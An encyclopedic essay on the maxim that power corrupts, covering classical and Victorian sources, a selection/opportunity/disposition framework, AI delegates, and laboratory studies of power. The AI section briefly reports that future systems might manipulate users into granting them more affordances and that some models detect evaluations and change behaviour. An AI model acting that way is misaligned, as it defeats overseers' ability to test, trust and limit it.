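# Whether holding power changes the person or AI system that holds it

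## The maxim that power corrupts and three ways it could be true

The saying that power corrupts is a claim about how authority over others affects the behavior of those who hold it. Writers have made some version of this claim since antiquity. Psychologists began testing it in laboratories in the 1970s, and economists and political scientists have looked for evidence of it in the records of officials. Since about 2008, a smaller group has argued over whether it would apply to artificial intelligence. The question has become practical because companies now let AI systems write software, run computers and buy things online with little supervision.

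Power here means control over outcomes that other people or agents care about. An office is a position with formal authority to decide for others, such as a judgeship or a seat on a town council. Someone can have power without holding an office, as a rich donor does. An AI delegate is an AI system authorised to make decisions or take actions on people's behalf.

Anyone who gives a candidate power has to predict how the candidate will use it from a record made with much less power or none. The would-be mayor has been an honest lawyer, the would-be treasurer kept clean books at a smaller club, and the AI system has passed several thousand tests. If power corrupts, such a record is weaker evidence of good conduct in power than it looks. How much weaker depends on why power corrupts, and the old authorities whom people quote as if they agreed had quite different reasons in mind.

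### Bias, Plato and Tacitus

One of the oldest answers is a saying of Bias of Priene, a Greek statesman of the sixth century BC, that ruling office "will show the man". Aristotle quotes it in his discussion of justice in *Book 5* of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, and he supports it by observing that many people are virtuous in their own affairs but not in their dealings with others, which a ruler cannot avoid. Holding office can therefore reveal a side of a person's character that private life never tested. On this view, office does not change people, and it can reveal good character as easily as bad, so there is reason to expect surprises when someone takes power but no particular reason to expect decline.

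Plato set out a darker view in the second book of *The Republic*, where Glaucon, one of Socrates' companions, argues that people are just only for fear of the consequences. Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd in the service of the king of Lydia, who takes a gold ring from a corpse and finds by accident that turning its setting inward makes him invisible. Gyges then arranges to be one of the messengers to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. Glaucon argues that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, both would end up doing the same things.

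Glaucon says he does not hold this view himself and wants to hear Socrates refute it. In the tenth book, Socrates concludes that the soul should act justly whether or not it has the ring. But the story is a clean thought experiment because the ring removes the chance that anyone will catch Gyges without changing what he wants. If Glaucon's two men really would behave alike, looking for better people to put in charge is useless, since the differences we see between people in ordinary life are only differences in what they can get away with.

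Glaucon's brother Adeimantus takes the argument further. He suggests that most people who condemn injustice do so because cowardice, age or some other weakness keeps them from committing it. His proof is that such a man, once he obtains the power, "immediately becomes unjust as far as he can be". The word "immediately" is important because a man whom power slowly corrupted would take time to become unjust. Adeimantus makes exceptions for people with an inborn hatred of injustice and people who have attained knowledge of the truth, so his claim is slightly weaker than his brother's.

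Plato also raised a difficulty about records themselves. Glaucon describes a perfectly unjust man whose skill earns him a perfect reputation for justice, and who "bears rule in the city" because people think him just. So the person who most wants office for bad ends has the strongest motive to build a good record beforehand. To find out whether a man loves justice or only its rewards, Glaucon proposes taking the rewards away and giving the best of men the reputation of the worst. The procedure would be cruel, but it follows the logic of a controlled experiment, in which the investigator removes one possible cause to see whether the behaviour continues.

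The Roman historian Tacitus begins his *Histories* in AD 69, a year in which four emperors ruled Rome in turn. The first was Galba, whom soldiers killed that January at the age of 73. Tacitus's often-quoted verdict, in the Church and Brodribb translation on Early Christian Writings, is that Galba was by common consent "equal to empire, had he never been emperor".

The passage around this remark does not really support the usual reading, that power spoiled a good man. Galba had earned his good record while holding office. He had a high military reputation from Germany, had governed Africa with moderation and had later shown the same integrity in Spain. Tacitus describes a man of average character whose indolence passed for wisdom because of his noble birth and the dangers of the period. Galba also indulged his friends and freedmen (former slaves, who often ran a Roman grandee's affairs), which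 did no harm when they happened to be honest, but when they were worthless he was, in Tacitus's judgement, culpably blind. He had these faults before he became emperor, but they did far more harm in an emperor than in a governor.

A few lines earlier, Tacitus gives the reverse case, which gets much less attention. Titus Vinius disgraced himself in his first campaign, and people later suspected him of stealing a gold cup from the emperor Claudius's table. Vinius then governed southern Gaul with strict integrity, though a voter who relied on his private record would have rejected him.

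Tacitus reports doubtful rumours about Vespasian, who won the civil war, from before his accession, but adds that he, unlike any emperor before him, changed for the better once he had power. This is a claim about real change in a person, but in the opposite direction from the maxim. It is uncertain how strong this evidence is. Damon (2006), in *Potior utroque Vespasianus*, points out that the surviving books of the *Histories* cover only about the first eight months of Vespasian's reign, which he spent away from Rome, so nobody knows how Tacitus judged the remaining decade. The Romans of 69 considered him better than the other two contenders, Otho and Vitellius, "but not necessarily good", as Damon puts it.

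### Pitt, Acton and Creighton

The modern wording of the maxim took shape in English politics. On 9 January 1770 William Pitt the Elder, by then Earl of Chatham, attacked the House of Commons for expelling John Wilkes, an elected member, and seating a rival whom the voters had rejected. Unlimited power, he told the Lords, "is apt to corrupt the minds of those who possess it". Pitt located the damage in the mind, which none of the Greeks had done. He was speaking of an assembly, not a king, and of power that no law restrains. Just before this, he had said that the present members had no design against the constitution but could not foresee what excesses they might be carried to later. If that is right, a sincere promise to behave well in office is poor evidence of later conduct, because the person making it cannot foresee how power will change them.

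Lord Acton, a Catholic historian, wrote his version in a private letter to Mandell Creighton on 5 April 1887, which is in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. Creighton was an Anglican clergyman and historian who edited the *English Historical Review*. Acton had just written a hostile article for the journal about two volumes of Creighton's own *History of the Papacy*. According to an editors' note in *Acton on Moral Judgements in History*, Acton sent Creighton the article with a covering letter that called it "the work of an enemy".

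Acton and Creighton disagreed about how historians should pass judgement. Creighton had described the later medieval popes as tolerant and enlightened. Acton replied that popes from Innocent III onwards had built a system of persecution, with its own courts, officials and laws, and that calling such men tolerant was like calling the French Terrorists tolerant. More generally, he could not accept that historians should judge "Pope and King unlike other men", with a presumption that they did no wrong. He thought any presumption should run against the holders of power and grow with their power, since the historian's verdict had to make up for the lack of a legal one. The famous sentence follows directly: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

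The maxim began as a rule about where to place suspicion, and Acton offered it to a fellow historian who he thought was placing it badly. People often paraphrase it as "Power corrupts", dropping the words "tends to". Read strictly, that version is false if even one official stays honest. "Power tends to corrupt" can be true however many officials stay honest, because it means that corruption happens more often, or to a greater degree, than it otherwise would, so testing it requires a comparison. Acton's second clause has no "tends to" and is a much stronger claim. Together with his remark about a growing presumption, it suggests that corruption increases with power, a relationship that an investigator could look for.

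In the letter's less famous next sentence, Acton wrote that great men are almost always bad men, "even when they exercise influence and not authority", and still more so when one adds the tendency or the certainty of corruption by authority. He was claiming both that great men are usually bad to begin with and that authority makes them worse. The first claim doesn't entirely exclude the effects of power, since influence is a kind of power too and might also corrupt. Acton especially rejected the idea that office improves people, writing that there was "no worse heresy" than that the office sanctifies its holder.

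Acton's evidence was mostly a list of examples of the general wickedness of men in authority, including Luther, Calvin, Henry VIII, Philip II, Elizabeth I, Cromwell and Louis XIV. The list has no comparison group. In the advice to historians that he enclosed with the letter, Acton wrote that no public character had ever survived the publication of his private letters. That may well be true, but he had no comparable collection of ordinary people's letters. He also advised historians to base their final judgement of a man on his worst action. By that standard the powerful will look worse than everyone else even if their characters are no different, because they have many more ways to do something terrible. Acton contrasted Ravaillac, an assassin of no rank whom any historian would hang, with William III, who was said to have ordered a minister to wipe out a Scottish clan. Ravaillac killed with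 a knife and had no minister he could order to carry out a massacre.

In his answer of 9 April, Creighton conceded most of the facts. He agreed that the morality of men in power is almost always lower than that of the mass of people, but he disagreed about the reason. He wrote that the actors of history were "men like myself, sorely tempted by the possession of power", and hemmed in by the institutions they represented, the popes more than anyone. He also wrote that a wrong committed for an institution disturbs the wrongdoer's conscience less than a personal wrong does. Temptation was the main part of his explanation but not all of it, since this last remark is about what office does to a man's feelings.

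Power can hem in the person who holds it, which is easy to miss because people tend to think of power as simply being able to do more. Damon discusses an example from Tacitus. After Otho's soldiers had made him emperor, they demanded the execution of Marius Celsus, a loyal friend of the dead Galba. Otho wanted to spare Celsus, but although he could order a crime, he did not yet have enough authority to prevent one. He saved Celsus by feigning anger, having him put in chains and promising a heavier punishment later. Someone who judged Otho only by his public acts would have seen this as cruelty.

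Near the end of his letter, Creighton recalled the politician John Bright telling him over dinner that if people knew what statesmen were like, they would hang them all. Creighton asked whether that would improve matters. The answer depends on which explanation is right. Hanging them would help if statesmen are a bad sort of person, at least until more of that sort took office, but if the trouble lies in the position, their replacements will soon behave the same way.

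Acton used his maxim only to condemn rulers, but Herbert Butterfield noticed in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931, reproduced by Eliohs) that it could excuse them as easily. If power corrupted a ruler, then the power is partly to blame.

### Selection, change in disposition and new opportunity

The maxim that power corrupts could be true in three ways. The first is selection, in which those who gain power already differed from those who did not. The second is change in disposition, in which holding power alters what the holder wants, notices or feels. The third is new opportunity, in which the holder's disposition stays the same but power offers options or secrecy that were absent before.

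Sorted this way, the old sayings make different claims. Glaucon's ring illustrates only new opportunity. Bias's saying is close to it but isn't pessimistic. Pitt, who spoke of minds, meant that power changes a person's disposition for the worse, while Tacitus wrote that it changed Vespasian's for the better. Plato's unjust man with the spotless reputation is a case of selection, and Acton combined selection with change. Opportunity, change in disposition and selection may all be at work at once in any real body of officials.

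An invented example shows how the three ways add up. Suppose 10% of people outside office take public money when they can, for example by padding a claim, and 30% of officials do. A newspaper would report the gap of 20 percentage points as proof that power corrupts. Now suppose somebody could also find out how the same officials would have behaved in different circumstances.

| Who, and in what situation | Share who take public money |
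|---|---|
| People outside office | 10% |
| The officials, had they stayed outside | 18% |
| The officials, offered the same options and secrecy without the office | 25% |
| The officials, in office | 30% |

The step from 10 to 18 is due to selection, because the officials were a somewhat worse group from the start. Offering them the options and secrecy that go with the job, and nothing else about it, moves them from 18 to 25, so 7 points are due to new opportunity. Actually holding the office, when the options are already the same, moves them from 25 to 30, so the last 5 points are due to a change in disposition.

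The general formula has two terms:

observed gap = effect of office on its holders + prior difference

In the example, this is 20 = 12 + 8, or (30 − 10) = (30 − 18) + (18 − 10). The formula holds for any numbers because the number subtracted in the first term, here 18, is added back in the second. The first term is the sum of opportunity and change, 12 = 7 + 5.

That division is less solid than the rest, because it can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose that holding office without any new options would raise the officials' rate only from 18% to 20%, since a person with a changed outlook but nothing new to steal does not steal much more. If we count the change in disposition first, it accounts for 2 points and opportunity accounts for 10. Both divisions are correct, because the two causes work partly through each other and arithmetic can't fully separate them.

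The parts can also have opposite signs. If the officials had been like Vespasian, office might have added 7 points through opportunity and taken away 5 through a new sense of duty, leaving a total effect of only 2 points. A small gap between officials and everyone else is therefore weak evidence that office does nothing.

We can also use the example to estimate roughly how much a clean record lowers the risk that an official will steal. Of every 100 officials, 82 would have stayed honest outside office. If we assume that office improves nobody, the 18 who would have stolen outside office also steal in it. The other 12 who steal in office then come from the 82 honest ones, which is about 15% of them. A clean record therefore cuts the risk from 30% to about 15%, which is useful but far from a guarantee. If selection were the full explanation, a truly clean record would cut the risk to zero.

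Nobody can observe the two middle rows of the table, because the same person cannot both take office and stay out of it. Researchers have to find someone to stand in for the missing case, and each explanation needs a different stand-in.

Researchers can test for selection by comparing future officials with other people before any of them takes office. Plato's warning applies here, because people who hope for office have a reason to behave better than they otherwise would, so the comparison may understate the true prior difference. The best way to measure the whole effect of office is to assign it by chance. If an organisation drew lots among the candidates, the holders and non-holders would be alike on average before they started. Close elections sometimes approximate such a lottery, so researchers can compare narrow winners with narrow losers.

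Neither of these comparisons separates opportunity from change, because that requires holding one of the two fixed. Glaucon's way is to give people the keys and the privacy without the title and see what they do. The other way is to give some people a role or a feeling of power and then offer everyone the same choice, so that different options cannot explain any difference in what they choose. It also helps to watch people after they leave office. If office had only supplied the options, the ex-officials in the example should drop back to 18%, whereas a lasting change in disposition would keep them above it. This last test would miss a change that wears off with the job.

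Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Perfect vetting would pick officials no worse than anyone else, removing 8 of the 20 points. Audits and spending limits reduce the opportunity for corruption. Short terms make the most sense if holding office gradually changes people.

### How developers train, test and deploy an AI delegate

The same question now arises about language models, which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text, produce text and, when used as agents, take actions through software. Some writers expect AI to be immune to corruption, but the question applies whether or not they are right, because people observe how a system behaves when it has no authority and then give it some.

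According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers build such systems in stages. In the first, pre-training, a model processes billions or trillions of examples. The model is a network of simple connected units, and whenever it makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. Over weeks or months, the model learns a broad range of information about the world. Developers then shape its behaviour in post-training by training it further on chosen examples and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the ones they do not. They typically alternate between post-training and testing until the test results meet their specifications.

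Selection has a counterpart in AI. A model released to the public has a good test record partly because its developers kept adjusting it until it had one. That record may reflect a good disposition or only one that does well on tests, a distinction like the one Glaucon drew between being just and seeming just.

Once the test results are satisfactory, the developer connects the model to other components, such as a chat interface or a filter for harmful content, and deploys it. Until the next update, the deployed weights are ordinarily the ones that were tested. The model's behaviour can still vary, because it also depends on the input, which includes instructions, documents, the conversation so far and results from other programs. With the same weights, the model can politely refuse a request in one setting and comply in another.

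Agents make this dependence more serious. Developers turn a model into an agent by giving it tools, such as memory, a web browser and control of a computer, and writing code that lets it plan, act, look at the result and act again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these tools and the code connecting them to the model "scaffolding". One company can use a model to answer questions about invoices while another uses the same model to pay them.

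Those two companies differ in affordances, which are actions that a situation makes possible, such as spending money or deleting records. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines an AI system's affordances as the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as internet access and the ability to run code or prompt other AI systems. It distinguishes affordances from capabilities, which set a ceiling on what a system could do. Affordances help determine how close the system gets to that ceiling in a particular setting. The people who deploy a system can narrow its affordances with permissions, for instance by letting an agent read a database but not write to it.

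An AI delegate's affordances are roughly equivalent to Gyges's ring. A model that answers invoice questions without access to a bank account cannot misdirect a payment, so the fact that it never has shows only that it lacked access. Its affordances may also grow beyond what the developer gave it. The *Playbook* warns that advanced future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more, much as Gyges used the ring to get himself sent to court.

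The gap between a record and a job is an example of what engineers call a distribution shift, a systematic difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it later encounters. This happens when a vision system trained on daytime photographs is used at night, or when a model tested only as an adviser gets the authority to act on its own advice. The shift may be harmless, but because the job involves different situations from the tests, somebody has to argue that the test results still apply.

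An AI delegate is easier to study than a mayor in one respect, because the developer can run the same weights a thousand times with a payment account and a thousand times without one, then compare the results. The 18% in the worked example is only a guess about how the officials would have behaved if they had not held office. The usefulness of the AI comparison depends on how closely the test resembles the job and whether the model can tell them apart. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can already distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour in response.

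## Experiments on the abuse of authority since 1971

Psychologists can rule out selection by giving authority to volunteers at random, for example with a coin toss, but they are then no longer studying people who sought power for themselves. A student who wins a toss and is in charge for an hour may not behave like someone who spent twenty years trying to become a minister.

Even when an experiment assigns power at random, the people who receive it may behave differently because they have new opportunities rather than because their disposition has changed. It therefore matters in each experiment whether people with and without power faced the same choice when the researchers measured their behaviour.

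### The Stanford and BBC prison studies

In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo set up a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University. According to Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* (2017), a coin toss divided 24 undergraduates into guards and prisoners. The guards soon became abusive. They forced prisoners to do push-ups, refused to let them use the toilet and made them sleep on concrete, according to MacLellan's *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (2013). Zimbardo stopped the experiment after six of the planned 14 days.

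In 2004 Zimbardo drew on his Stanford prison experiment when he testified for Ivan Frederick, an American guard accused of abusing inmates at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. He argued for a milder sentence because very few people could have withstood the atmosphere there. The Pentagon blamed the abuse on a few "bad apples", but Zimbardo blamed the prison itself, which he called a "bad barrel". Butterfield had noticed people using the maxim that power corrupts in this way, to shift part of the blame from the person to the power. Frederick was sentenced to eight years and served just under three.

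In 2019 the French researcher Thibault Le Texier published an article in *American Psychologist* based on the archive of the Stanford prison experiment. Before the prisoners arrived, Zimbardo and his assistants had told the guards what kind of atmosphere to create. On one recording, the student who played the warden urges a reluctant guard to be tougher. Le Texier also found that the researchers had let the guards believe they were helping with a study of the prisoners. One of the harshest guards later said that he had been acting a part taken from a prison film.

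Zimbardo answered that real guards come under much heavier pressure from their superiors than his did. This is a fair point about prisons, but it changes the claim. A guard who is cruel because the man running the prison wants him to be is obeying, and he has no power in that relationship. The experiment had no group of uncoached guards, so nobody can work out how much of the cruelty came from the role and how much from the coaching. It is therefore poor evidence for a change in disposition. It is also weak evidence for the effect of new opportunity, because the guards had encouragement as well.

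Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran a different kind of mock prison for the BBC in December 2001, with 15 men. They randomly chose five to be guards, told them to keep the prison running, and let them decide how. These guards were uneasy about their authority and never agreed on how to use it. On the sixth day, prisoners broke out and the guards' regime collapsed. The men then tried to live as a commune of equals. The commune soon began to fail too, and a few of the men proposed to take over as new, much harsher guards. Haslam and Reicher ended the study after eight days.

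The BBC guards had most of the Stanford guards' opportunities for abuse and made little use of them, so a uniform and a set of keys are not enough to make people cruel. However, the BBC guards knew that a television audience would see what they did, and few real guards are that accountable. Roles were assigned at random at the start, but the would-be tyrants at the end had put themselves forward, so self-selection had returned within about a week.

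### Kipnis's managers

David Kipnis's 1972 paper "Does Power Corrupt?" examined how managers treat workers. This is a much milder subject than prison, but the experiment was better because it had a comparison group. According to MacLellan, each of 28 business students supervised workers from a distance and had to keep their output up. The workers did not exist, and Kipnis had fixed their output in advance, so every manager saw equally good work. Half of the managers could raise a worker's pay, deduct from it or transfer the worker elsewhere, while the other half could use only words to influence the workers.

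Managers with these powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in 32 of them, or 16%. Managers without the powers used persuasion every time because they had no other option. This first result almost by definition reflects the new opportunities that the powers gave managers. It is also not obviously corruption, since offering a raise is normal for a manager.

Kipnis also asked all the managers afterwards to judge their workers' ability and value to the company, and whether they would rehire or promote them. The managers with power gave significantly lower ratings. The more often one of these managers had tried to influence the workers, the less he thought they were worth. Managers without power were almost three times as likely to say that the workers' effort came from the workers' own motivation, while those with power tended to attribute it to pay or another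 external cause. Asked whether they would like to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke, 79% of the managers without power said yes, compared with 35% of those with power.

Everyone answered the same questions about the same output, so a difference in options cannot directly explain these gaps. They are evidence that power changed how the managers saw other people. But part of the change may be sensible, because a manager who has just offered a raise cannot tell whether the worker sped up for the money, while one who offered only encouragement knows that no raise was involved. The reluctance to have coffee is harder to explain this way. But with 14 managers in each group, the percentages come to 11 people against 5, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty.

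Later research supports the general pattern in the ratings. Georgesen and Harris (1998), in *Why's My Boss Always Holding Me Down?*, pooled the available studies of power and performance evaluation and found that as people's power rises, they rate others more negatively and themselves more positively. The size of the effect varied a good deal, mostly with the studies' methods, so its direction is better established than its size.

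MacLellan searched the literature and wrote to specialists, but found no published direct replication of the 1972 experiment. He then ran a small one himself. Seven students managed two imaginary workers who were supposedly solving Sudoku puzzles. Four of the seven could give a two-dollar raise, threaten a two-dollar deduction or fire someone. MacLellan counted only two uses of power in 28 messages and suggested that the norms of management had changed since 1972.

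However, MacLellan counted only threats of punishment, and one of the two threats came from a student who had no power to punish. All four managers with power offered their workers the raise, which is one of the powers Kipnis counted, so in that respect they behaved much like the managers in his 1972 study. MacLellan found no difference in how the two groups rated their workers, but with only four managers in one group and three in the other, he would rarely have detected one.

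### Leaders who could take their followers' money

The guards and managers in these experiments gained nothing by treating people badly, but most worries about officials concern abuse that benefits the official. Economists study this with a simple experiment called the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide some money and the others have to accept the result.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), adapted the game to vary how much power the dictator had. In their first experiment, they recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly appointed 162 of them as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about real money, knowing the followers were in the same room.

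By default a leader received 220 points and a follower 190, with 100 points worth $5.60. The leader could keep this split, give each of them 210, or take an extra 50 points while the follower lost 60, which reduced the total payout. Some leaders had three followers, who shared the loss of 60 between them. Some had a fourth option, in which the leader gained an extra 150 points and the followers lost 180.

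Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues ran the same game at a European university, paying in euros, and analysed the choices of 149 leaders (*Does power corrupt the mind?*, 2019). The table gives the share of leaders who took money in either form. The figures for Bendahan and colleagues are predictions from their statistical model, and those for Giurge and colleagues are simple counts.

| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
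|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

In the Swiss experiment, both kinds of power increased taking by about the same amount. In the repeat, the fourth option raised it from 25% to 51% overall. Extra followers made no clear difference, although 149 leaders are too few to rule out a modest effect.

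Bendahan and colleagues interpret their result as a change in the leader's mind. In their model, a leader enjoys the money but feels some discomfort at taking more than other people think justified:

leader's satisfaction = money received − c(p) × amount taken beyond the norm

Here c(p) is the discomfort a leader feels for each unit taken beyond the norm, and they assume that it falls as power, p, rises. A leader breaks the norm when the money gained from another unit outweighs the discomfort. On this account, power makes leaders more likely to break the norm because it reduces their discomfort at doing so.

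The experiment did not measure c(p), however, and a leader with an unchanging conscience could behave in the same way. If breaking the norm at all bothers her as much as losing 100 points would, she will break it for 150 points but not for 50. She will therefore start taking money when she gets the fourth option, even though her character has not changed. The effect of extra followers has a similar explanation. With three followers instead of one, the leader still gains 50 points, but each follower loses only 20 instead of 60. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may therefore think they are doing less harm to each person.

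The choices in the repeat fit this reading fairly well. Of the leaders with three options, 25% took the 50 points, while of those with four, 29% took the 50 points and 22% took the 150. Almost all the additional taking came from leaders who chose the 150 points, an option the first group did not have.

Giurge and colleagues also tested directly whether power changed how the leaders thought. After learning their position but before dividing the money, the leaders worked through three moral dilemmas unrelated to the game. In one, a doctor has to decide whether to give a suffering patient an overdose of painkillers. The test measures how much weight people give to principles such as justice, rather than to social approval or their own advantage. Leaders with three followers scored six or seven points lower than leaders with one. The average score was 39 out of 100.

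Everybody had the same dilemmas, so this is some evidence that leaders' dispositions changed. But the leaders with three followers did not take noticeably more money. The fourth option, which did make leaders take more, had no significant effect on their moral reasoning. Giurge and colleagues report signs that having more followers may have indirectly led to more selfish choices by weakening leaders' principles, but they call the evidence only suggestive, and it disappeared in some versions of their analysis.

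In their second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues came closer to testing what people ordinarily mean by corruption. Before appointing any leaders, they asked 270 students what a responsible leader should do. About 81% chose the default, 16% chose the even split, and only 3% thought a leader should take the extra money. The researchers announced these results to everyone. They then analysed 168 leaders, who each started with one follower and made 15 decisions in three stages of five. The researchers randomly assigned 72 of the leaders to receive two more followers in the second stage and the most profitable option for taking money in the third. The other 96 kept one follower and the same options throughout.

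Many leaders did what they had just condemned. Among those who had said that a leader should not take the money, 53% of the low-power group and 81% of the high-power group took it at least once in the last two stages. The extra power caused the gap of about 27 points. The 53% matters just as much to anyone who has to judge a candidate by his statements, because these leaders went against their stated view when they had complete control over only one stranger's pay. They had nothing to lose when they answered the poll, and they did not yet know whether they would be leaders or followers.

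The timing counts against one version of Acton's maxim, in which power wears down the character of whoever holds it. The 96 low-power leaders had unchecked control for the whole game and got no worse. The model's estimate of their chance of taking money in all five rounds was 14% in the first stage, 13% in the second and 15% in the third. For leaders who gained power, the estimate rose from 20% to 25% when the extra followers arrived, which could easily be due to chance, and then to 39% when the new option gave them more to take. But a laboratory session is too short to show the slow corruption that people fear in a long-serving official.

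### Whether participants guess what the researcher wants

Sturm and Antonakis argue in *Interpersonal Power* (2015) that much of the experimental evidence on power mixes the effects of power with the effects of participants guessing what the researcher expects. A volunteer who is told that he is the guard, or the boss, can form a fair idea of how the psychologist thinks he will act, and may act that way. The Stanford experiment is the plainest case, since the researchers partly told the guards what they wanted. The objection also applies to power priming, which later became the standard method. Participants usually write about a time when they had power, and may then guess that the study is about power.

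Antonakis and his colleagues designed the Swiss money games with this problem in mind. Their instructions did not call any choice selfish or antisocial. In the first experiment, each leader saw a single set of options and did not know that other leaders had more or fewer. Asking the leaders whether they felt powerful might have revealed the purpose, so the researchers had 90 other students rate the positions instead. Real payments also give leaders a motive other than pleasing the experimenter, and a leader who takes money actually harms somebody in the room.

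Payment does not answer the objection completely, because a leader who guesses that the researchers expect greed can act greedily and be paid for it. The announced poll is a better safeguard, because it made clear that leaders were expected to show restraint, and they took the money anyway. The second experiment is still open to the objection, because a new and very profitable option appeared for the last five of the 15 decisions, and some leaders may have thought they were meant to use it. This is less of a concern in the first experiment and in the repeat by Giurge and colleagues, where nobody saw the options change.

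### Who abuses power, and when

About a fifth of the leaders in the strongest position in the first Swiss experiment still took nothing. In the second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues used personality questionnaires and saliva samples collected weeks earlier to study what sort of person abuses power. Leaders who scored high on honesty took less at the start, but their taking grew with their power about as much as other people's did. Choosing honest leaders would therefore have lowered the starting level without preventing the rise. The estimate is imprecise, so honesty may limit the rise by an amount too small to detect in a sample of 168.

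The effect of added power on the growth in taking was more than twice as large among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone (1.91 against 0.81 on the model's scale). Bendahan and colleagues measured the hormone but did not administer it, so something associated with high testosterone could be the real cause. Sex is the obvious candidate, because the men's levels averaged more than five times the women's, but the researchers adjusted for it.

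In *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism* (2018), Mead, Baumeister and colleagues examined how such people might think. They told each participant that he or she had scored highest on a leadership test. They then told a random half that they would be the "Boss" of a group task, with the right to instruct and evaluate the others and divide the rewards. The rest expected equal control and equal shares. While waiting for the task, which never took place, 192 people filled in questionnaires about narcissism and about how acceptable they found various abuses of power, such as taking credit for a subordinate's idea.

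Being made boss increased people's sense that they deserved special treatment and their willingness to misuse power if they had high testosterone, but not if they had low testosterone. The bosses did not come to think of themselves as grander or more admirable, which agrees with Kipnis, who had found no effect of power on self-esteem.

Participants answered before they had a chance to do anything, so new opportunity cannot explain their answers, and the design is well suited to finding a change in disposition. The evidence is thin, however. The test of whether the effect on misuse of power depended on testosterone met the usual threshold of 0.05, with a p-value of 0.039, but the same test for entitlement missed it, at 0.091. The title of boss raised people's feeling of power only from 55 to 63 on a scale of 100, and all the results rely on what people said about themselves.

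The study by Mead and colleagues is also not quite a replication of the Swiss result, because it compared each person's testosterone with that of others of the same sex. A woman with high testosterone for a woman therefore counted as high. In the Swiss study, Bendahan and colleagues had used the raw level and argued specifically against comparing within each sex, because they said it answers a different question.

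Moral identity, or how important being a moral person is to someone's idea of who they are, may also influence how power affects people. DeCelles, DeRue, Margolis and Ceranic reported in 2012 that power made people more selfish only when their moral identity was weak. In their experiment, participants recalled having power or described an ordinary day, and then drew points from a shared pool. The pool was the same for everybody, so the result concerns disposition. This is hard to reconcile with the Swiss finding that honesty did not protect leaders from the effects of power, but remembering power is a much weaker test than having actual control over a stranger's money.

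Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh had found something similar in 2001 for how people think about relationships. People with a communal orientation attend to what others need, while people with an exchange orientation expect to get back about as much as they give. In one experiment, participants were given a subtle reminder of power, such as a seat in a professor's chair, and then divided a set of exercises between themselves and an absent person. According to MacLellan, exchange-oriented participants left more of the work to the absent person, while communal participants took on more of it themselves.

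Everybody again had the same options, so power must have affected what people wanted or noticed, but its effects went in opposite directions depending on what they were already like. This is close to Bias's saying that office will show the man. Averages can hide these effects, because a group with equal numbers of both types could show no overall effect of power.

The kind of power may also matter. The University of Kent's *Power corrupts but can also ennoble the same person* (2018) summarises three studies by Aleksandra Cislak, Aleksandra Cichocka and colleagues of people working in organisations in Poland and the United States. People with more power over others tended to be more aggressive and exploitative, while those with more control over their own life and work tended to be less so. High positions tend to provide both kinds of power, which could help explain why senior people do not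 all behave alike. These associations among people already in their jobs could also reflect selection, since aggressive people may seek positions that let them control others.

Experiments that assign power at random do not account for the desire for power, which may matter a great deal. *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self*, in Nautilus, describes a review in which the psychologist Melissa Williams lists this desire among the main traits that steer leaders towards ethical or unethical conduct, along with personality, individualism and values. Many students who become leaders by lot would never have applied for the role. If power most affects the people who most want it, as Mead and colleagues suspect, these experiments understate the problem among real leaders.

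Circumstances can restrain even people with the wrong traits. Like Gyges with his ring, the leaders in the money games were anonymous and no one could punish them. Bendahan and colleagues note that most real leaders consider the chance of getting caught, and they propose adding that chance to later games. Giurge and colleagues had excluded some leaders whose sessions had too few students to guarantee anonymity. When they included those leaders, the fourth option no longer had a statistically significant effect. Perhaps leaders take less when they can tell whose money it is, but this is a guess from about a dozen people.

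Other researchers have deliberately varied accountability. Rus, van Knippenberg and Wisse reported in 2012 that powerful leaders served themselves less when they expected to have to justify their decisions. Pitesa and Thau reported in 2013 that powerful participants made more self-serving decisions than others when taking risks with other people's money. Having to answer for how they reached a decision restrained them more than having to answer for its outcome. A manager who answers only for results may still gamble with someone else's savings because the gamble might succeed.

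## Experiments on judgement, empathy and risk since 2003

The leaders in the money games had real control over another person's pay, so it was hard to tell whether power had weakened their conscience or given them more to gain from behaving badly. Since 2003, many psychologists have avoided this problem by using power priming, which makes participants feel powerful without giving them any control. Because the feeling gives participants no new options, any effect on their behaviour suggests a change in disposition. The method is inexpensive and separates the two explanations fairly well, but its limitation is that participants don't actually hold power.

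### The approach and inhibition theory

Much of this work draws on a theory from *Power, Approach and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2000), a Stanford working paper that became a journal article in 2003. The theory builds on an older idea that people have one motivational system for pursuing rewards, the approach system, and another for avoiding harm, the inhibition system. The inhibition system interrupts whatever a person is doing and makes them watchful and uneasy. Powerful people have access to many rewards, and few people can punish them, so power should activate the approach system. People without power face more threats, which should activate their inhibition system more often.

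| | More power | Less power |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Rewards, and what other people can be used for | Threats, punishment and other people's interests |
| Thinking | Quick and automatic | Careful and deliberate |
| Emotion | More positive | More negative |
| Action | Disinhibited | Inhibited |

This theory is about disposition, although the change starts with opportunity. Power holders look for rewards because more are available to them. It is not really a theory of corruption, since a disinhibited person might insult a colleague or jump into a river to save a child. Its prediction about attention is the closest to Acton's maxim. If people without power watch other people's interests because they have to, those who gain power may stop watching and no longer notice whom they are hurting.

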